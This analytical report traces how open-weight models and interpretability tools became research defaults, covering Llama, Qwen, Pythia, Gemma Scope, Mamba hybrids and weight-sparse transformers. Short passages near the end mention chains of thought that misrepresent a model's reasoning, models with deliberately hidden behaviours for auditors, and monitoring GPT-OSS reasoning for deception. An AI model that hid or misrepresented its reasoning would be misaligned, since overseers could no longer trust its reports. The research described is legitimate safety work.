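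Dunivin found that papers from Chinese institutions use Chinese models far more often than other papers do. Growth in Chinese research would therefore raise Qwen's share even if no researcher switched models. It can't explain why researchers outside China moved to Qwen for reinforcement learning. Measuring Qwen's share over time among authors with no link to China would show how much of the rise comes from growth in Chinese research, but nobody seems to have published this.

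The evidence therefore best supports good results at small sizes as the cause of the change, with frequent new versions helping to sustain it. Qwen accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives about eight months after the release of version 2.5, which is roughly the speed Liebowitz and Margolis would expect of a better product. The shared template made the change easier because most tools for Llama also worked with Qwen.

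### Dependence on sponsors and hosts

Researchers can keep using a default model for some time after its developer stops supporting it. At the end of 2025, Interconnects found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models, although Meta was no longer updating or supporting them. About 10% of new derivatives were still built on them. Existing Llama models still work, and researchers still need them for comparison with earlier results, but anyone who wanted a stronger version had to switch to another developer's models.

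In April 2026 Meta launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, with closed weights. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. Researchers who had built on Llama had no influence over either decision. Qwen's users depend on Alibaba in much the same way, and the head of the Qwen team left in March 2026. It is too early to tell whether his departure will affect the models, since the main counts of papers and downloads end between March and June.

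Pythia has been less exposed to this problem, because a researcher who studies its training needs a complete record of something that has already happened, and new versions would not improve that record. Pythia did also rely on donated computing power, which came from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B, and EleutherAI said in *Announcing 20B* (2022) that it was delaying the public download by a week to thank its donors. EleutherAI has since moved from mainly releasing models to studying them, and Pythia is still in use.

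All of these models also depend on the websites that distribute them. Stoltz and colleagues list seven major sites that host open-weight models and note that companies own all seven. For instance, Alibaba launched ModelScope, and Google owns Kaggle. Stoltz and colleagues suggest two non-profit alternatives, Codeberg and Zenodo, the latter an academic data repository run by the physics laboratory CERN.

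The ownership of Hugging Face became a more pressing question in September 2026, when Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI and releases its own open models, the Nemotron family, which compete with others on the site. It has promised to keep Hugging Face open, but a change in storage limits, search results or access rules could now favour one developer's models over another's. Outsiders might find such a change hard to detect, because much of the evidence about which models people use also comes from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand, for example, got their historical download figures from its staff.

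A group that wants its release to stay useful for years can reduce this risk cheaply by storing the weights, data and checkpoints in more than one archive, but finding another sponsor to pay for new versions is much harder.

### The ATOM Project

Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 to persuade Americans to do that. Interconnects published the project's founding text, which argues that the United States was losing its lead in AI research because researchers everywhere were building on Chinese models. At the time, Chinese organisations had made the ten highest-ranked open models on Arena.

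The reasons for the campaign are mainly national. Lambert expects the country whose models people study to gain influence, attract students and benefit first from new methods. He also reports worries that Chinese models might contain hidden security flaws or reflect government censorship. Another argument, about the quality of research, is that American scientists were doing much of their work on reinforcement learning with models they had not built and did not fully understand.

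Lambert recommends that the country maintain at least one laboratory, and preferably several, devoted to open models and equipped with more than 10,000 leading GPUs. By comparison, Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 GPUs, and the main run for Olmo 3's reasoning model used 1,024. Lambert thinks dividing the money among many small projects would fail because none could train a leading model. He wants the laboratories to produce both very large models and a family of smaller ones, ideally with their training data and checkpoints. Companies, charities and the government would share the cost.

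Lambert's plan fits the history of Qwen fairly well. It aims for capable models in many sizes with regular updates, and treats openness about data as an additional advantage. Large sums of money might not be enough, though, since Meta had more computing power than Lambert asks for and still lost its position.

American models have not yet regained their place as the default. Chinese models led them by 23 million downloads in August 2025 and by 428 million by March 2026. American developers have had some success with larger models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did very well for its size, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, had about 11 times as many downloads after 60 days as the tenth-ranked model in its class. The campaign did not lead to GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released the same month, and it would be hard to show that it influenced Nvidia.

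### Which features made each one a default

| Family | Whose default | Main attraction | What its position depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | People who study training and model internals | Checkpoints, matched sizes and known data order | A complete record that stays available |
| OLMo | Nobody's yet, though it is a leading choice for studies that need recent models with known data | Public data for every stage, including reasoning | Continued funding for a non-profit |
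| Llama | Most researchers using open models in 2023 and 2024 | Strong models that fitted common GPUs, and later the software built for them | New versions from Meta |
| Qwen | Most researchers using open models since 2025, especially for reinforcement learning | Mathematics and programming ability at small sizes | New versions from Alibaba |

People adopted Llama and Qwen because the models performed well, and each needed a large company to keep paying for improvements. A small safety group could more easily achieve a position like Pythia's. Pythia's users study how models work inside, and they are also the people whose attention such a group most needs if it wants a particular design to be studied.

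Pythia had the advantage of being an ordinary transformer, so its users could reasonably hope that their findings would apply to the models everyone else was using. A researcher who spent a year on the checkpoints of a state-space or weight-sparse model would have less reason to expect that, however complete the records were.

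## Case histories: analysis and evaluation tools

Pythia's users also had software that already worked with it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of what determines whether a model repeats a fact from its training or a contradictory statement in the prompt. The researchers tested the original study's models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and added Llama 3.1. They loaded all three through TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing a model's internal calculations. If such a library doesn't support a model, researchers have to write the missing software before they can study it this way.

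### One task on two models

As a model processes text, each block produces lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to record how much each word draws on the others in GPT-2's first block, then change some activations and see how the prediction changes. In the TransformerLens migration guide, one line of code loads GPT-2, and another runs it on a sentence and returns the prediction and labelled activations. Other supported transformers use the same labels, so code for GPT-2 needs little change to run on Llama. To change an activation, the researcher writes a short function and gives the library the label where it should apply the function.

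Making a single change to a model is not much harder without such a library. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and set three numbers in its 17th block to 10, which reversed the meaning of its answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The change took six lines of code in PyTorch, the general-purpose software that most developers use to build models, and three in the team's own library, NNsight.

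A full study of an unsupported model takes more work:

1. **Find the activation in the model's own code.** Developers arrange the same calculation differently. For example, TransformerLens's technical documentation notes that Baichuan, a Chinese model family, computes the three inputs to attention with one combined table of weights, whereas many other models use three.
2. **Make the model keep it.** Fast attention code usually discards the attention pattern as it goes. TransformerLens therefore switches the Swiss model Apertus to slower code that keeps it.
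3. **Check that the model still gives the same answers.** Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many small networks, are especially sensitive. As TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains, a tiny numerical error can send a token to a different network and become much larger.
4. **Rebuild whatever depends on the activations**, such as tools that someone trained on a different model.

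The first three steps might take a few days for an ordinary transformer but weeks for a state-space model, which has no attention pattern to record. The researcher would have to study the model's running state instead, and Mamba's fast code does not store that state for every token. The researcher would then have to interpret it without the methods that others have developed for attention.

### TransformerLens and NNsight

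Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, created the software library TransformerLens. In a 2025 comment on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, he wrote that open research software is valuable because it speeds up the work of people outside large organisations. Another commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. A repository can be anything from a student exercise to a major project, so the count shows wide use but not how much research came from the library.

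For years, TransformerLens contained its own version of a transformer, and programmers had to fit every new architecture into it. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), this took considerable effort, introduced bugs and left the library behind the field, while requests for particular models piled up. Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, released a new version in April that leaves each model's original code in place and uses an adapter to attach the standard labels. The number of supported models rose from about 200 to 9,000, across 48 architectures.

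Most of these architectures are transformer variants. The new version also includes two Mamba architectures and several hybrids, but Larson calls this support rough and lists proper support as a goal for the following year. Mamba had been public for more than two years by then.

NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues developed mainly at Northeastern University, works with PyTorch models in general, including custom designs. It needs no separate adapter for each architecture, and researchers can use whatever labels the model's developers chose. It can also send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models running, so a researcher without enough GPUs to load the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 can still change its activations.

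The group built NDIF because interpretability researchers were mostly studying weak models. In their review of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used no open-weight model that scored at least 40% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They suspect engineering difficulties are part of the reason, though some researchers must have chosen small models on purpose, as Pythia's users often do. There are no good public figures on how many people use NNsight, but other interpretability tools now support it.

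### Autoencoders and SAELens

Recording activations does not explain them, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of activations x, turns it into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from those features:

- features: f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W₂f + b₂
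- quantity to minimise in training: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights that training adjusts, and σ sets weak features to zero. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. For one model with 2,304 activations at each position, a fairly small autoencoder has about 16,000 features. Researchers guess what a feature represents, such as online fraud, by looking at the passages that activate it, and then test the guess by strengthening or removing the feature.

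An autoencoder fits only the model and the location within it that its training data came from, though it often still works on a chat version of the same model. Rewriting code isn't enough to adapt it to another model family, so researchers have to train a new one. This makes autoencoders much more likely than a general library to keep researchers on a particular model.

SAELens is the usual software for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and two colleagues released it in 2024, partly to support AI safety research. According to the documentation, SAELens autoencoders can work with any PyTorch model, although the software integrates most closely with TransformerLens. The documentation's opening example loads an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2, so a newcomer who follows it starts with Gemma.

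SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* lists 1,220 GitHub stars for the library. Other people also publish autoencoders in its format, which is more informative than the star count because stars are only bookmarks. For example, the Hugging Face user dams2005 did this for one of the Olmo 3 reasoning models in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, but it released a method for studying how a model reaches an answer. The company said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that it wanted to help other researchers study what happens inside language models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features without installing anything.

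The method replaces the small network in each block with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces the network's output through readable features. If the attention patterns are held fixed, each feature's direct effect on later features can be calculated by simple multiplication. The program calculates these effects for a prompt such as "The capital of France is", removes the weak ones and draws the rest as a graph. The researcher can then change a feature to see whether the answer changes as expected from the graph.

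The first version covered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Google had released Gemma 3 two months earlier, but the Gemma graphs used transcoders from Google DeepMind's earlier work on Gemma 2. The project probably stayed with the older model because those transcoders already existed.

By 2026, circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* also listed transcoders for Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3. The library runs on TransformerLens by default but needs NNsight for Gemma 3, an option the library's documentation describes as slower and still experimental.

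Other groups have extended the method. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes work at Fudan University that adds attention to the graphs, using a small Qwen3 model. Neuronpedia also lists software from EleutherAI that trains transcoders on modest hardware. In a 2026 update, Neuronpedia reports that circuit-tracer now supports a type of transcoder trained by researchers at Meta. All of this work is on transformers. The original Mamba has no separate small network in each block, so an ordinary transcoder has nothing to replace.

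### Gemma Scope

The transcoders for Gemma 2 came from Gemma Scope, the first of two large sets of tools that Google DeepMind trained and gave away. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain that the cost of training autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Earlier work had mostly covered small models or a single layer of a larger model, and some of the larger models were closed. The team wanted a complete set of autoencoders so that researchers could follow a calculation from layer to layer.

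Google DeepMind released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) hoped it would help people study more complex behaviour, such as attempts to get round a model's safety training and chains of thought that misrepresent its reasoning.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: all layers of the 2B and 9B models, three layers of the 27B | Gemma 3: all layers of all five sizes, from 270M to 27B |
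| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every size |
| Main tools | Over 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting different levels of sparsity | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Four-layer tools for every size, and all-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
| Activations or other data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
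| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the storage and parameter totals for the second set. Lieberum and colleagues also say that the first set, Gemma Scope, took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 44,000 GPU-hours for that, which would cost roughly $90,000 at $2 an hour. The true cost was probably much higher, because this estimate leaves out storage and salaries and assumes newer chips than Google DeepMind mostly used.

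Even so, it is about 3% of the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A typical academic with four GPUs could not have done it, since four H100s would have needed about 15 months. Google DeepMind did this computation once, and anyone can now use the results under a permissive licence.

### Whether researchers followed the tools to Gemma

Gemma is a useful test because it is not the general default. It appears in under 2% of papers that use a single model family, but is much more prominent in research on sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, evaluated Gemma Scope and also trained new autoencoders on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It could have trained those on another family, so Gemma's appeal was evidently not only that it saved researchers from training their own autoencoders.

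Once a few groups had used a model for this work, others had a further reason to choose it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on combining several autoencoders, points out that all the language models it uses, including Gemma 2, had already been used in earlier autoencoder research.

Researchers also moved to the newer tools. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatically written descriptions of features hold across languages and rewordings. The researchers chose Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2 to audit the tools people use, and repeated the main tests on Llama. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested autoencoders for Gemma, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, but every figure in its main text uses Gemma Scope 2.

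These papers show that Gemma is a common choice for autoencoder research, but not how large its share is or how much of that share is due to the tools. Nobody seems to have counted autoencoder papers by model before and after either release. The effect of the first release would be hard to isolate anyway, because Google published the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope on the same day.

Gemma Scope 2 offers a better test because Google released it in December 2025, nine months after Gemma 3. If the tools attracted researchers, the number of autoencoder papers on Gemma 3 should have risen after that release by more than the number of other papers on Gemma 3. The comparison would have to allow for any growth or decline in autoencoder research across all models.

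Alibaba has since released similar tools for Qwen, the general default. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for all layers of seven Qwen models, including mixture-of-experts models. It covers only one of the three places in each layer that Gemma Scope covers, and mostly base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders for Qwen3's chat models, but for the 8-billion-parameter version they cover only the first nine layers. Gemma still has the more complete tools. If Gemma's lead in autoencoder research came mainly from Google's early start, that research should now begin to spread to Qwen.

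Neuronpedia's 2026 list already includes autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3, GPT-OSS and Llama. David Chanin, one of the SAELens developers, trained several of these sets himself. Gemma's advantage may last longest in studies that need autoencoders for every layer, because an individual can train a few but not thousands.

Most likely, expensive tools can make a model family the default in a subfield that depends on them, even when most researchers elsewhere prefer another family. Gemma was also a capable, ordinary transformer, so researchers gave up little by choosing it. Its history is much weaker evidence on whether tools could draw researchers to a weak model or an unfamiliar architecture.

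### Evaluation software

Tools for testing a model's behaviour restrict the choice of model far less. EleutherAI built its Language Model Evaluation Harness so that researchers could give different models the same questions and score them the same way. Pythia's makers used it to test their models, and Hugging Face used it for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking it has since retired. The harness needs only the text a model produces or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, so it works both with models that use attention and with models that keep a running state.

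The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released Inspect in 2024. Inspect can run longer tasks in which a model writes code or uses other tools inside an isolated computer environment. It also works with closed models through their developers' services. A researcher can swap one model for another by changing a setting, which makes it easier to add a new model to a comparison.

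Such software has more influence over what researchers measure. If the standard tests cover only knowledge and programming, a weight-sparse transformer will look like a poor model, because the score doesn't reflect how easy it is to understand. A safety group could add a test that does, for example by giving auditors a fixed time to find a behaviour deliberately hidden in each model. The results could confirm a favoured design's advantage or show that it doesn't exist.

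### Tools as a means of influence

Maintaining software costs much less than training a leading model. The TransformerLens team asked Manifund's donors for $30,000 to cover the rest of 2025, about 1% of the estimated cost of Olmo 3's training run. The request covered upkeep and a redesign, not the years of work already put into the library. A set of autoencoders costs more, but it can build on a model that a large company has already paid for. In the worked payoff example, both kinds of tool would raise a model's fit without the maker having to match anyone on quality.

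Making research easier does not by itself give a group much control over what people study. TransformerLens now supports so many architectures that it hardly favours any one transformer family, and its maintainers add models largely because users ask for them. Gemma Scope steered researchers more strongly towards one family because its autoencoders work only with Gemma models. A group that wants to promote a model design would do better to train tools for that design than to write another general library.

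An open release's influence also depends on whether people stay interested in its method. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the Google DeepMind team has given lower priority to basic research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, although it still hopes the new set will be useful. It also says that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, will switch its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. New researchers may therefore continue to learn on Gemma after some of the people who built its tools have turned to other questions.

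Tools can keep research focused on the transformer architecture as well as on a particular model family. TransformerLens organises models into parts such as attention and small networks, and circuit-tracer depends on both of these parts. Researchers can still use the available software to study other architectures. For example, they can already record activations in a state-space model with NNsight, and could train a sparse autoencoder on them. But they would have fewer trained tools, tutorials and earlier results to start from.

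This disadvantage may soon shrink somewhat. Larson is developing a way for Claude to write the first draft of a TransformerLens adapter, and hopes eventually to automate the whole job. Automating the programming would help most with unfamiliar architectures, since they need the most new code. Researchers would still have to train autoencoders and work out which measurements make sense for a different design.

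Favoured designs that change only how a model is trained would need little more than new autoencoders, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers already have a page on Neuronpedia. The developers of a state-space model would have to support a small research programme before they could expect many outside researchers to join it.

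## Case histories: releases meant to spread a different design

No design released for safety reasons has become a research default, though designs promoted for speed have spread much further. Two academics created Mamba, the best documented of the speed designs, and modified versions now run inside models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Mamba's history is therefore the best available test of the second link in the argument for favoured designs, that what researchers study influences what leading developers build.

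### How Mamba works

State-space layers save memory by keeping a fixed-size state instead of a record of every earlier token. Until 2023, most of them updated the state by the same rule at every token, so they could not keep an important word and ignore the filler around it. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the rule depend on the token. In the simplest case it is

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × current token

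where g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token. When g is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its state. When g is near 1, it drops what it had and starts again. In one test, a model has to copy certain tokens that are scattered at irregular intervals among filler. Changing only the update rule raised accuracy from 18% to 97%.

Earlier state-space models trained quickly by using a mathematical shortcut that works only if the rule for updating the state never varies. Mamba's rule does vary, so Gu and Dao instead wrote a program that keeps the state in a GPU's fastest memory and recalculates intermediate states during training rather than storing them. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. If Hooker is right about the influence of hardware, researchers might not have adopted the design if it had run badly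 on the chips they already had.

### Models matched to Pythia

Gu and Dao released their code and five language models. They trained the models on the Pile with Pythia's tokenizer and for the same 300 billion tokens, which allowed a direct comparison with Pythia. The scores below are average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Mamba model | Score | Nearest Pythia model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 44.7% | 160M | 40.6% |
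| 370M | 50.0% | 410M | 48.2% |
| 790M | 57.1% | 1B | 51.9% |
| 1.4B | 59.7% | 1.4B | 55.2% |
| 2.8B | 63.3% | 2.8B | 59.1% |

The largest Mamba model outscored the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which scored 61.7%. But Pythia was a weak baseline, because its developers had put consistency ahead of performance. Gu and Dao also compared Mamba with transformers trained with a stronger recipe, which included the rotary embeddings, RMSNorm and SwiGLU that Llama had popularized. Mamba roughly matched them at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, so much of its lead over Pythia probably came from better training rather than from the lack of attention.

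Pythia's good documentation was enough to help a rival architecture in this case. A group can promote its own design at little expense by training on the same data and comparing its results with Pythia's published scores. Researchers have since used the matched models to try interpretability methods on both architectures.

RWKV took a similar course seven months earlier. Bo Peng developed it with a large group of volunteers and academics, many of them from EleutherAI. An RWKV layer takes a weighted average of earlier tokens in which each token's weight fades with distance. The model learns how quickly the weights fade, but unlike in Mamba, the rate doesn't change with the text. The model can update the average one token at a time, so it doesn't need to reprocess earlier tokens.

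Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, trained six models on the Pile, from 169 million to 14 billion parameters. They found that, with equal amounts of computing, these models performed about as well as Pythia and two other transformer families. They also trained 45 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and showed that RWKV improves with more computing about as predictably as transformers do. However, RWKV was very sensitive to how a prompt was written and ordered.

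RWKV came out before Mamba and offered a model five times the size of Mamba's largest. Yet Nvidia used Mamba's successor in its mixed designs, and Alibaba chose a related layer called Gated DeltaNet. The most likely reason is that RWKV performed worse. In Gu and Dao's tests, the 3-billion-parameter RWKV scored 59.6%, about the same as Pythia and nearly four points below Mamba.

### Adding some attention back

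Researchers soon found weaknesses in Mamba. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) tested how well different designs pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Mamba did worse than a transformer on one of two tests with artificial languages, while models that combined Mamba and transformer layers generally did as well as either.

Researchers at Nvidia then ran a much larger test, with Gu and Dao among their co-authors. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained several models with about 8 billion parameters on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while Mamba scored 28% and its successor, Mamba-2, scored 29%. Guessing would give 25%. With 3.5 trillion tokens the gap nearly closed, as the transformer scored 50% and Mamba-2 scored 49%.

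The models without attention were also bad at finding a given person's number in a long phone book included in the prompt, and more training did not fix this. They had to select what to keep while processing the entries, before the prompt gave the name to look up.

Waleffe and colleagues solved this by putting back a little attention. Their model had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 small networks and only four attention layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. On 23 tests with longer texts, the two were about equal overall, although the mixed model had trouble with three that required answering questions from several documents. They predicted that the mixed model would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer, because it had to keep a record of earlier tokens in only four layers instead of 32.

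Nvidia released the code and weights of the Mamba-2 and hybrid models, and Waleffe and colleagues said they hoped this would encourage others to adopt the approach.

### Mixed designs at Nvidia

Nvidia itself adopted the approach within a year, in its Nemotron-H models. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), they were at least as accurate as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size and up to three times as fast. Nvidia also gave similar chat training to an 8-billion-parameter transformer and a mixed model, and the two did about equally well. The comparison was useful because a design that learned to predict text well might still have responded badly to later training.

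The layout of these models shows their academic origin. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a study of training models with less precise numbers, copied the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H and lists 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 24 small networks. The experimental model of 2024 had the same numbers of Mamba-2 and attention layers. The five main settings inside each Mamba-2 layer also match those of the pure Mamba-2 model from that experiment. Waleffe and colleagues had taken three of the five unchanged from Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 paper.

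Nvidia has since made the models much larger. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters that keeps the Mamba-2 layers but replaces the ordinary small networks with a mixture of experts, so it uses only 3.2 billion for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as the largest original Mamba. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company credits Dao and Gu for the Mamba-2 layer, which it uses to save memory while the model generates text.

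People have built on these models without needing to care about the architecture. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super further trained on Welsh conversations, legislation and parliamentary proceedings, among other data. Anyone who adapts Nemotron this way also adopts its Mamba-2 layers, much as Pythia's users got its separate token tables.

In the study of number precision, the researchers could copy the Nvidia model's architecture and most of its training settings, but Nvidia had not published the exact training data. They used a mixture from the Olmo family instead.

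### Mixed designs at Alibaba

Alibaba's recent models combine attention with Gated DeltaNet. Researchers from MIT and Nvidia introduced this layer in 2024, in a paper whose title presents it as an improvement on Mamba-2. Like Mamba, it has a fixed-size state, but it is more careful about what it writes there. The state works as a table that links keys to values. For each token, the layer

1. fades the whole state slightly, by an amount that depends on the token
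2. looks up the value that the faded state already gives for the token's key
3. writes only the difference between that value and the new one

Suppose the state returns 2 for some key and the text now pairs that key with 5. A simpler layer that only adds would then return 7. Gated DeltaNet adds 3 and returns 5, provided nothing has faded and it writes the full correction.

The Qwen team compared three attention designs in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). It trained three models with 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used full attention in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one of them used Gated DeltaNet and the other used attention restricted to the last 128 tokens.

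| Design | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 49.9% |
| Mostly short-range attention | 51.2% |
| Mostly Gated DeltaNet | 53.8% |

The Gated DeltaNet model beat the full-attention model on eight of the nine tests and lost on the other, one of the two programming tests. The Qwen team warns that the comparison does not establish which component caused each improvement. Still, Alibaba and Nvidia both found that a model could do slightly better with most of its attention removed, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

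Open software also helped. Alibaba compared its own program for running these layers with one from an open library by two outside researchers, and found its own two to three times as fast in the forward pass of training. It then published its program.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports that Qwen3.5 needs only about a quarter of the usual memory for earlier tokens because only its attention layers, a quarter of the total, store them. The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the software for training them is less mature and crashed one of the runs described in the guide. According to the guide, three teams independently settled on this three-to-one ratio because more attention layers wasted memory and far fewer made their models forget too much.

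Nvidia now compares its models with Alibaba's. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model handles 2.34 times as much work per chip as a similar Qwen3.5 model and 1.90 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Nvidia chose the workload and sells the chips, so an outside test might give different figures. All three models are mixed designs, so the comparison is no longer between a transformer and its challenger. Nvidia's paper *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) states that the company is also paying for further work on the layer that Alibaba uses.

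Not every developer has moved in this direction. MiniMax, a Chinese company, released a model in early 2025 that replaced attention in most layers with a substitute that needs less compute, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October.

Qwen is the general research default, so its change of design may affect what academics study more than Mamba's release did. A researcher who replaces an older Qwen model with Qwen3.5 gets a model in which three quarters of the layers have no ordinary attention. The counts of papers by model family cannot show how many people have made this switch, but Lambert and Brand's download figures show heavy early use. After 60 days, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had 8.75 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class. An earlier mixed model, Qwen3-Next, was second in its class by May 2026, with 15.3 million downloads.

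### What Mamba's history says about developers

There is strong evidence that Mamba, an academic design, reached developers. Gu was at Carnegie Mellon and Dao at Princeton when they published it. Nvidia cited their work, kept their settings and invited them to take part in its tests. Nvidia's Nemotron-H came out about 16 months after the first Mamba paper.

This supports only part of the second link. The argument for favoured designs depends on developers building what many researchers study, and Mamba was never a research default. Nvidia began its large test within six months of the paper's appearance, when few academics had published on Mamba. Gu and Dao's results, their working code and their contact with Nvidia seem to have mattered more than the number of people using their models.

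Developers also had a commercial reason for interest. Serving each token costs money, so a layer that needs less memory pays for itself. They would have no such reason to want a design whose main benefit is that researchers can read it, unless customers or regulators demanded it.

Both companies also adopted only part of the design, putting some attention back because the pure version was worse at looking things up. Partial adoption could matter a great deal for a safety-led design. If developers made only some of a model's weights sparse, for example, the remaining dense parts might contain the behaviour that people most wanted to inspect. Before releasing a design, its makers could test how much of the safety benefit remains when half the layers are ordinary.

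It is harder to say what would have happened without Mamba. Peng and colleagues were already working on a similar idea, and Gu and Dao list several other attempts to replace attention. Developers under pressure to cut costs might have reached a mixed design anyway, perhaps a year or two later. The history shows that academics can influence Nvidia and Alibaba, which publish their designs, but there is no public evidence on whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use such layers in their leading closed models.

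### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are the clearest example of a design released to make models easier to understand. Gao and colleagues began with an architecture close to GPT-2. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

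One task was to decide whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. Near the start of the model, one unit detects a quotation mark and another records its kind. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, so a person can check all of it. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

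A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at larger sizes, a sparse equivalent of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion to train. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They see room to improve both the training method and the software, but do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

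The models that OpenAI released learned only from Python code, which rules them out for most research on conversation or reasoning.

Later researchers have both studied the released models and trained sparse models of their own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights in one of the released models. They also tested two models that Drori trained on simple children's stories and published in 2026, a small sparse model and a dense one of the same architecture. The sparse model has a dense final section, which recovers some of the ability lost to sparsity. Short descriptions of when a weight matters held up for 9.6% of the sampled weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

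Drori's two models share an architecture and training data, so they give better evidence that sparsity helps than the earlier comparison with Pythia. Drori also trained new sparse models instead of only examining OpenAI's, which is evidence that the idea is spreading. Someone could have done this from the paper alone, so for a design this small, publishing the method may influence research more than releasing the model.

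### GPT-OSS and its reasoning text

When OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it said that it had not directly trained their chains of thought to look acceptable. Training still changed the reasoning indirectly, because it rewarded other things, such as the correct answers that the reasoning led to. OpenAI hoped that avoiding direct training would keep the chains of thought useful for spotting deception or misuse, and that other researchers would use the models to develop ways of monitoring chains of thought.

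Leaving out a penalty is not known to make a model less capable. It does make the reasoning text less presentable, and OpenAI advised developers to filter that text before showing it to users because it could contain false or harmful material.

The models themselves were among the most downloaded of their sizes, although they appeared in only 0.7% of the single-family papers that Dunivin counted in 2026. They are capable, use the familiar transformer architecture and come with a permissive licence, and the smaller one runs on a good personal computer.

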